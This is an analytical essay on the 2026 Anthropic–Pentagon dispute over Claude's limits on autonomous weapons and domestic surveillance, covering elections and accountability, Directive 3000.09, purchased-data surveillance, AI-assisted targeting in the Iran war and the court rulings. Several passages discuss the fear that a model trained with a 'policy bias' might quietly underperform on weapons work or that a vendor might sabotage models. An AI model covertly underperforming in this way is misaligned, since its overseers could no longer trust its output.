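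Afina (2023) argues in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment* that the concentration of data and power in a few private companies practically puts them on a par with states, and wants regulation and democratic oversight to hold them to account. Starlink supports this argument better than Claude does, because SpaceX could decide day to day where its service worked, while Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered. A company that runs its model from its own cloud would be closer to SpaceX's position, especially if it had no rivals. The Pentagon has tried to avoid depending on one AI company by signing contracts with several. SpaceX is one of them, but its chatbot Grok would be much easier to replace than its satellites.

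## The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Nobody elected Elon Musk to decide whether Ukraine could attack the Russian fleet, and that bothers even some people who think he decided well. The Trump administration made the same complaint about Anthropic. It also argued that commanders must know their tools will work, and that arms makers do not choose missions. These arguments don't all justify the same policy, so they need separate treatment.

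### Voters cannot remove a chief executive

Hegseth wrote on February 27 that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His full post appears in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August order in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against him. *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Michael said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

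If a president misuses military AI, voters can punish him or his party, Congress can cut off the money, and a court may hear a case. If Amodei sets a foolish limit, Americans who object have no vote on his job, and the ownership rules that protect him from investors make him even less accountable. Amodei more or less agrees. When an interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one", according to Fortune (2025). He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions.

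Some critics of the administration also worry about setting limits by contract. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls the practice undemocratic, partly because it hides government choices from voters. The executive branch could ban AI in autonomous weapons by regulation but has not, and voters would not have learned this if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms.

But a company can decline to help with something without deciding whether it happens. Rozenshtein thinks that the military must be in charge of how it uses its tools and that companies may choose their customers. He sees no conflict in principle, because Anthropic can keep its red lines, the Pentagon can find another vendor, and "neither side gets to conscript the other." In *AI #158*, thezvi similarly writes that nobody disputes that the Pentagon is in charge, and that it remains free to do what a lab won't help with,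 as far as law and policy allow.

A further problem with Michael's version is that every supply contract contains terms Congress never passed, such as the price, and Congress has not required vendors to sell for every lawful use. If the authority of Congress matters most, his argument is a better argument for a statute than for the Pentagon's preferred clause. Uren, like Rozenshtein, wants Congress to write the rules.

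Hegseth also implied that more of the officials involved are elected than actually are. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary and his undersecretaries. Legislatures and courts limit the use of force too, though whether the American ones are in good enough condition to do so is a separate question. Foreigners whom the Pentagon watches or bombs have no vote in American elections. Peter Kirchschlaeger, a theological ethicist at the University of Lucerne, therefore wants states and the international community to decide together. In The Irish Times' *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left*, he proposes a United Nations agency modeled on the one for nuclear energy.

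The argument from elections seems stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance. A government that can profile millions of its own citizens could use the profiles against opponents and journalists, and so damage the elections that are supposed to keep it accountable.

### Whether Anthropic asked for a veto

Michael's memo of March 2 gave evidence for Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. He wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

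He described the approval role in a court declaration on March 24. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the August order, noted that this was an offer to relax the usage policy. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the policy.

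The meeting was probably the one at which Michael asked about a missile attack. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates that exchange to early December. Anthropic disputes the answer that officials attribute to Amodei, and its spokesman said "every iteration" of its proposed contract language had allowed missile defense.

If Michael's account is right, he had reason to be alarmed, since nobody should have to phone a supplier while a missile is in the air. The obvious remedy is an exception agreed in advance, which Anthropic says it offered. Even without one, Claude would have worked just as well for an officer who skipped the call and broke the contract term, so "veto" is a strong word for what was still a real legal restriction.

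The charge that Anthropic questioned an operation rests on its inquiry to Palantir after the Maduro raid. Albergotti reports that a senior Palantir executive took the inquiry as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Lin found that the administrative record does not show whether the Anthropic executive who asked doubted Claude's ability, had moral or legal objections, or meant something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude.

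In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit appeals court described what appears to be the same episode quite differently. The majority called it a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation, and said it left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". This is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memo, which says the contract "clearly permitted" the use.

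On the public evidence, Anthropic did not try to direct any operation. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which would be odd if he wanted control over its decisions.

### Whether the tool will work

The operational argument is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will do the task, and a supplier with strong views about the task creates doubt even if it has done nothing wrong. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this reasoning for the D.C. Circuit majority. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First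 Policy Institute, who supported the government in that case, similarly says Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

Michael's concern goes beyond refusals. Semafor quotes him as saying on a podcast that he doesn't want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons for him if it has a "policy bias", though he was happy for Boeing to build commercial jets with it. The worry is reasonable, because a model with a bias against weapons might do slightly worse design work without ever refusing a request, and testers could easily miss that.

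However, the clause the Pentagon demanded would not have fixed this. If Amodei had signed on February 27, the military would still have had the same model with the same training. Government lawyers told Lin that their fear of tampering with future models applied "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. The lawyers also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

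The doubt applies to every supplier, since OpenAI, Google and xAI also train dispositions into their models that outsiders cannot fully inspect. That is a good reason to make vendors disclose every restriction they build in, to test for undisclosed ones, and to keep a second supplier ready. Katsas would presumably answer that a company that has given up its contractual limits has less reason to train them into its next model. That is probably true, but signing a contract doesn't change what the company's researchers believe.

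His ruling may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

### What aircraft makers do and don't decide

The Pentagon argues from precedent that AI is like any other technology the military buys, so the military decides how to use it, as it does with the F-35 in Rozenshtein's example. The practice for foreign sales of American weapons supports the Pentagon's argument, because the US government, not the manufacturer, sets the conditions on how foreign governments use them.

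Anthropic's reason for refusing fully autonomous weapons resembles an aircraft maker's safety warning, but a maker's figures for speed and stress are advice that a commander may overrule in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition. A formal warning alone would have fit the precedent, although the Pentagon could then have ignored it. Anthropic's objection to surveillance has no real equivalent in aviation, because it concerns whether the customer ought to do something that the product may do very well.

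Comparing Claude to a plane also assumes that Claude is a tool. Uren thinks much of the dispute comes from the two sides' different views on this. The Pentagon sees a tool to use wherever it likes, while Anthropic sees something closer to an entity that needs guidance to work well. Unlike planes, people in the armed forces judge whether a target is legitimate, and they are taught military values. Uren argues that a machine intended to replace those people would need such values too. If the principles Anthropic trains into Claude were removed, someone would have to write replacements.

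This doesn't obviously favor the company. Armies have long trained their own soldiers, and few people would want a private firm to decide what a soldier should believe. But it does mean that "any lawful use" leaves open the harder question of how a model should act when a use is legal.

The recent precedent favors Anthropic, since the military had used Claude for about two years under terms that ruled out both uses.

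### The same rule under another president

Rozenshtein writes that it is easy to side with Anthropic against this administration, so he considers the reverse case. He imagines that an ordinary administration of either party takes office in 2029 and xAI refuses to let it use Grok to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law. He thinks the president should be able to drop xAI.

By Hegseth's reasoning, Musk would be an unelected executive obstructing lawful policy, and many people who supported Amodei would probably say the same. By Anthropic's reasoning, xAI may decline work it objects to. Both can be satisfied if xAI refuses and loses the contract, and the government hires another company, since Musk would then have no control over the asylum system.

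A company's refusal comes closest to a veto when the government depends on its product. The Pentagon says replacing Claude took about seven months. If asylum officers needed as long to replace Grok, claimants would wait and an elected government's policy would stall, even though xAI had only declined to take part. The government can avoid this by not depending on one supplier, or by negotiating a period in which a departing vendor must keep the service running.

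A new administration might also want to punish xAI, not just replace it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, warned that a contractor must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the ruling stands, the next defense secretary will have the same power over the companies this administration likes.

Someone could reply that the cases differ because Anthropic's limits protect people and xAI's would harm them. I think many readers would find that convincing, but judging some limits to be good doesn't show that companies should set them. Rozenshtein doubts that even Anthropic's limits are simple once Trump is no longer a factor, since AI analysis of public information might reveal real threats and autonomous weapons might in some situations reduce casualties.

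### What Americans told pollsters

Polls from early 2026 suggest that Americans want companies to have a say, though the answers depend on the wording and on party. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,976 adults that Morning Consult conducted on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Fifty-three percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Twenty-nine percent said companies should be required to give the military full access. Among Republicans, 43 percent supported the companies' right to restrict use.

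Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12. It asked what should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes:

- 42 percent said the company should have the right to decide, regardless of what the military wants.
- 23 percent said the two should work out a compromise.
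- 17 percent said the military should be able to use any important US-made technology, whether the company agrees or not.

In the dispute, 78 percent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth. If a Democratic president were in a similar dispute with xAI, the parties might well switch sides.

Some people who wanted AI companies to have a say in military use also supported penalizing one. In a survey reported by the marketing agency TEAM LEWIS, 61 percent wanted companies to have a major or limited say in these decisions, and 24 percent wanted the government alone to decide. In the same survey, 48 percent approved of labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and 24 percent disapproved. Morning Consult got nearly the opposite result when it asked whether penalizing the company was government overreach (47 percent) or necessary for national security (29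 percent).

These poll results are weak grounds for giving companies the final say. Morning Consult's main question offered a choice between a company's right to restrict its product and a duty to hand it over, so the 53 percent may only have opposed forcing companies to hand over their products, as Rozenshtein does. None of the questions distinguished Congress from the rest of the government, although people who chose "something else" in the Change Research survey often called for congressional oversight. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22 percent. The military and AI companies each got 14 percent, and a quarter were not sure. More than half of those surveyed had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

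### Building or owning the models

Even if private firms control the technology, the state could build its own. Days after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to *Gods and demons*, an Open Forum essay by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

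In a Fox News opinion article, Robert Maginnis, who spent decades inside the Pentagon, argues that the government should own its core military algorithms instead of renting them. He cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and calls for classified research under government control and a permanent corps of AI engineers with security clearances. He also wants Congress to require human control over lethal force and to forbid mass domestic surveillance by AI without strict constitutional safeguards. He agrees with much of what Anthropic wanted but objects to a company imposing it.

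Government ownership would end any veto the vendor has and would probably make restrictions easier to find, because the government could inspect the training. It would also be very expensive, judging by Anthropic's spending commitments. The Pentagon can already get a cheaper form of ownership by running and retraining open-weight models, but these may not be as good as the best commercial ones.

The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for democratic control. Officials hid it from the public and most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Wroe thinks governments cannot remain only customers and occasional regulators of AI, but he suggests new kinds of partnership with companies and does not settle on nationalization. If the Pentagon did build its own model, Anthropic's worry about surveillance would still apply, and there would be no outside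 supplier who could refuse to allow it.

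## How strong the government's own limits are

If every vendor signed an "any lawful use" clause, or if the Pentagon built its own model, only the government's limits would remain. Some are laws, which the Pentagon cannot change on its own. Others are instructions from a president or defense secretary, which a successor can withdraw.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds American forces whatever tools they use. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not attack when they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out these duties in most detail, but it accepts the duties. Its soldiers can face court-martial for war crimes.

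None of these rules mentions AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that people and states remain responsible however much software they use, but that responsibility becomes harder to assign when bad data, a wrong output and operator error all contribute to a death.

The law of armed conflict also does little about Anthropic's two red lines. A weapon that selected its own targets could satisfy all three duties if it reliably selected only enemy soldiers. The law doesn't cover peacetime surveillance of Americans at home.

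### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. It requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve them again before troops receive them. The first group includes the undersecretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael holds.

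The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. Someone has to exercise judgment about using force, but doesn't have to decide on each target. If a commander has good reason to think that only enemy warships are in some stretch of sea, and she releases a weapon that will attack any ship it finds there in the next six hours, she has exercised judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon decides whether the level was appropriate.

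US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. That is a decent reason, since a ship's defenses may have seconds to stop a missile, and a person approving each shot would be too slow. But the phrase gives outsiders no test for showing that the Pentagon has broken its rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up such ambiguities. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

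The Pentagon's categories also leave some cases unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's article on definitions describes a hypothetical case in which a drone swarm is sent after a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one at a time. Some weapons are also semi-autonomous only because of how their users operate them. Altius drones, made by the defense technology company Anduril, can reportedly find and track targets themselves, but an operator still decides whether to attack. Users could remove that step by changing their procedures, without modifying the drone.

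The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or "systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out software that recommends targets to people. Public Citizen's *A.I. Joe* points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, and that officials may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon declined to say whether it had granted any waivers. Under U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the Pentagon must now tell the defense committees within 30 days of issuing one. The public still learns little, and a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

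The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave Hegseth until September 3 to update it. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. Trump's instructions for the update concern "the chain of command and operational authorities" and do not mention human judgment.

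In April the Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a new chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The new edition also includes more on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well be true today, since the chapter concerns the future.

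### Why analyzing purchased data can be lawful

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant before the government searches someone's private papers or communications. For decades, though, courts held that people lose that protection for records they hand to a business such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, requiring a warrant when the police demand a long run of location records from a phone company.

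Government lawyers have read *Carpenter* as limiting only what the state can compel, which would exclude data that a broker sells willingly. In January 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone-location data, some of it from Americans' phones, and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for the purchases. Congress has restricted wiretaps and the records that phone and internet companies may give the government, but those laws mostly do not cover brokers who buy location records from phone app makers.

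Few statutes limit what an agency may compute from data it lawfully holds. Legislators wrote the main ones when the people and time needed to read records also limited what an agency could learn from them. A lawyer reviewing a project to profile a million people can therefore approve each step, because the broker was free to sell the data, the agency was free to buy it, and the model only processed what the agency already had. "All lawful uses" can thus include the surveillance that Amodei wanted to rule out.

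A court might reject this reasoning. The justices in *Carpenter* worried about how much a detailed record of someone's movements reveals, and a capable model reveals far more. But someone has to sue first, and people whose records pass through a classified project rarely find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign-intelligence surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that it had affected them.

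Internal rules give some protection. The DIA said that it kept the American data separate and had allowed searches of it five times in two and a half years, but a later director could allow more. Trump's June memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but analyzing purchased records may be neither unauthorized nor unlawful. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, accuses the administration more broadly of giving "lip service" to civil liberties.

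### Principles and presidential orders

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that people can audit the methods and see where the data came from, and "governable" means that the Pentagon can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. Applied strictly, these principles would rule out many systems. The government's own lawyers described Claude as one "black box" model among others, and such models are hard to audit. But the principles carry no penalties, and no court or outside body enforces them. In his January memo, Hegseth put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment", which shows that the principles now have little influence.

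Trump's June memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the guidance issued under it, which had listed uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid. The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. Like most presidential memorandums, however, it ends with a disclaimer that it gives no one a right to sue the government, so only people inside the government can enforce it directly.

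### Cuts to the offices that enforce the limits

Rules of this kind depend on officials who test weapons, advise commanders on the law and investigate mistakes. The Trump administration has removed or cut back many of them:

- On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge found that September that he had broken a law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate them.
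- In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.
- In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress, to 46 people. That was about half its previous staff.
- Since early 2025 the department has sharply reduced the resources for its civilian-harm programs, which it had been building since 2021. Just Security's article on civilian protection notes that the policies behind them remain intact on paper.

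The administration gave reasons for most of these changes. Hegseth said the test office was doing redundant work that no statute required, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. He said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to a president's orders. The White House told the inspectors general only that its priorities had changed. In the June memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and argued that public trust in the military depends on an unbroken chain of command. On that view, an adviser who can slow a commander without answering for the result weakens accountability.

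This argument has some merit, because a commander who can blame a lawyer or a tester may take less care. But the president and the defense secretary head the chain of command, so officials who answer only to them are a weak check when the problem is an order from one of them.

The offices shrank or changed hands, but the cuts don't show that they stopped working. The test office still exists, and the services still have lawyers. The critics include at least one Republican, Representative Thomas Massie. He introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, accusing him of having "dismantled the Department's civilian-harm mitigation infrastructure" before a school in Iran was bombed (quoted in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The resolution is an accusation, so what happened in the war is better evidence.

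### Maven in the Iran war

US forces planned their strikes on Iran in Palantir's Maven platform, formally the Maven Smart System. It draws on more than 150 kinds of data, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Air Force Times reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. It also reports that Claude both ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for the strikes.

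American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. According to Just Security's article on civilian protection, that is ten times what the military could process before Maven. The article also cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Over 40 days, US and Israeli forces struck about 17,000 targets, a pace the monitoring group Airwars called "near unprecedented in modern conflict".

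A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners chose many of them before the war began, so this is the pace of the strikes, not the decisions. A faster pace still makes mistakes more frequent at the same error rate. If one target record in a thousand is badly wrong and nobody rechecks it, such a mistake happens about once every ten days at 100 targets a day, and about once a day at 1,000.

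Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. In early testing it recognized tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 percent in snow. The system has changed a great deal since, and recognizing a tank in an image is a different task from combining many sources. The military has published no comparable figure from the war.

### The school in Minab

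On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The Pentagon has not published its report, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

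The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military site. That listing went into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day.

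Three sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, senior officers bypassed warnings in the platform for developing targets that the intelligence was years out of date. They did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg also blamed a compressed schedule, too much reliance on AI, and cuts to civilian-protection staff, who never reviewed the site.

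Nothing in the public record shows that AI decided to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said he believed a person made the decision, with AI helping on the targeting. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former officials who spoke to Semafor blamed human error. Palantir says it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. An early account, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, reports that Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

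Planners have made this kind of error without such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, largely because the planners' maps and databases were out of date. Outsiders do not know what "over-reliance" meant in practice at Minab. The people approving targets may have accepted Maven's list without opening the images behind it, or they may have looked but had too little time. It is also unclear whether Maven showed them how old the record was. Palantir has since built tools that recheck the original intelligence for gaps and inconsistencies, according to Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, so the company evidently thought that software could catch more.

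The cuts are only part of the explanation. A US official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years, and the analyst's note that got stuck dates from Trump's first term. A full civilian-protection staff might have spotted the playground, but it might not have reviewed this site among a thousand.

The aftermath is better evidence that enforcement is weak. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a full intelligence review that the DIA almost always carries out. Cohen's sources attributed this to leaders' memory of a DIA review that had undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. Hegseth later fired the agency's director. But a US official told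 CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

That investigation reached Central Command, which ran the war, in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling colleagues they planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report had not appeared by late November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and Central Command pointed to its October symposium on reducing civilian harm.

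Other bodies have reached conclusions without the report. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither body can punish anyone. The law of armed conflict had a clear rule for this case, but if the critics are right, the body responsible for enforcing the rule had also broken it.

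### Whether companies are the only check left

People who defend company limits can make a fairly strong argument from this record. No statute plainly forbids either of the uses Anthropic refused. The Pentagon interprets its own directive, and the administration has reduced the staff who oversaw the Pentagon's work. A vendor knows its product, has something the Pentagon wants and can refuse particular uses. Plummer, in *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon's AI innovation pipeline*, calls the situation a "policy vacuum" that forces agencies and technology companies to interpret the rules themselves. He wants Congress to fill it, but defenders of company limits can argue that someone has to enforce limits until it does.

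Anthropic's two red lines would not have prevented the Minab strike, because a person approved it, so the weapon was not fully autonomous, and it did not involve spying on Americans. The Pentagon's weakness in checking targets is therefore a poor reason to rely on those two limits, though it may be a reason for vendors to build in warnings that are harder to skip.

Critics rightly say that companies are no more accountable than the officials they would be checking, and voters have even less hold over Amodei than over Hegseth. But a vendor can only refuse to supply a surveillance project, not order one, so its refusal adds a second check. Suppose, with invented figures, that Pentagon lawyers stop 80 percent of abusive projects and a vendor independently stops 30 percent. Together they stop 86 percent (1 − 0.2 × 0.7), 6 points more than the lawyers alone. If the lawyers stop only 20 percent,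 the two together stop 44 percent, and the vendor adds 24 points. A company's limits therefore add the most when the government's are weakest, though in this example 56 percent of abusive projects would still go ahead. The 30 percent figure is also generous for a vendor that cannot see how the military uses its model.

A vendor that acts as a second check on the government can also block a project that ought to go ahead. After Musk refused to extend Starlink's coverage, a Ukrainian official blamed him for later deaths. The case for a second check is much stronger for domestic surveillance, where a wrongful refusal mostly causes delay, than for an army under attack.

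Another worry is that legislators will do less if companies set limits themselves. The history gives this some support. From 2024, Claude's terms for military work quietly ruled out both uses, and Congress showed little urgency. After the arrangement collapsed in public, five senators with national security experience introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, which Just Security's article on civilian protection calls one of the first serious congressional efforts of its kind. The war in Iran must also have prompted them in part. Still, the episode suggests that Congress feels more pressure to act when a company refuses publicly than when limits are hidden in contracts. Companies that want a law could help by publishing their terms.

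A stopgap can also become permanent. The government's "appropriate levels" standard, for example, has been in force since 2012 without ever becoming a statute. Company limits might last in the same way if officials, vendors and legislators all found them convenient. One solution is a contract clause that ends a vendor's restriction once a statute covers the same use.

The more likely danger at present seems to be that the companies' limits will disappear before Congress has replaced them. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The Pentagon has also been signing agreements with vendors that leave the law as the main limit.

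## What a government may lawfully do to a company that refuses

A company can hold a limit against a government only if it can survive refusing, and that depends partly on which penalties the courts allow. A government has four main ways to respond to a refusal:

- It can buy from somebody else.
- It can bar the company from defense systems, so that other contractors cannot use its products in military work either.
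- It can press the company's other customers and partners to cut ties with it.
- It can compel the company to supply the product on the government's terms.

The Trump administration did all of these to Anthropic except compel it, which it threatened to do.

Hardly anyone disputes that the government may buy elsewhere. In the California case, US District Judge Rita Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A Lawfare article on the case likewise says the government doesn't need "extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". But the Supreme Court has held that the government generally may not end a contract to punish the contractor's speech on public matters, unless its own interests outweigh the speech. At the July hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

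### Compelling a company to supply

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other orders. Hegseth raised it at the February 24 meeting as a way to get Claude without the two restrictions. The government never used it for that purpose, so no court has decided whether the act allows this.

Anthropic could have contested a priority order under the Act's regulations, which allow a supplier to reject one if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were regular terms because they had always been in its policy for military work. The government could have answered that Anthropic's terms were negotiable, since it had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions for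 the Pentagon. The government would have had more difficulty defending an order to retrain Claude to refuse less, because Anthropic could have said that it sold no such product.

Compulsion would mainly have secured future models, since Anthropic could not switch off the one already in use.

Like Amodei, some senators thought this threat contradicted the risk designation. They called the combination an "incoherent and extreme position", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The two can be consistent, since a buyer may worry about a supplier because it can't do without the product. But the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models, and it makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to deliver more of them. Lin treated the threat as evidence that the fear was not genuine.

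### Pressing others to cut ties

Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's February 27 ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. They asked Lin to assume that, since he had no such authority, he had not meant it literally. She refused, noting that he had declared the order effective immediately and that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

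The order had effects before any court could block it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defense work for the Food and Drug Administration. In court, the government described the formal designation under the statute at issue in California much more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, and even as a general tool for writing military software. By then, many contractors were already looking for replacements.

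### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made two formal designations on March 3, each under a different statute. The statutes sound nearly identical, but their definitions of a supply-chain risk differ in a few words that mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that source might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
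| Products covered | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25 |

Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to be filed in the D.C. Circuit and no other court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. According to A&O Shearman, a law firm, section 4713 also covers more purchases, including products with embedded information technology.

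The early rulings differed. On March 26 Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, without requiring the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

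### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Lin read section 3252 as a law against secret attacks, such as sabotaging a system or planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin reasoned that the statute's restrictions would mean nothing if a secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust.

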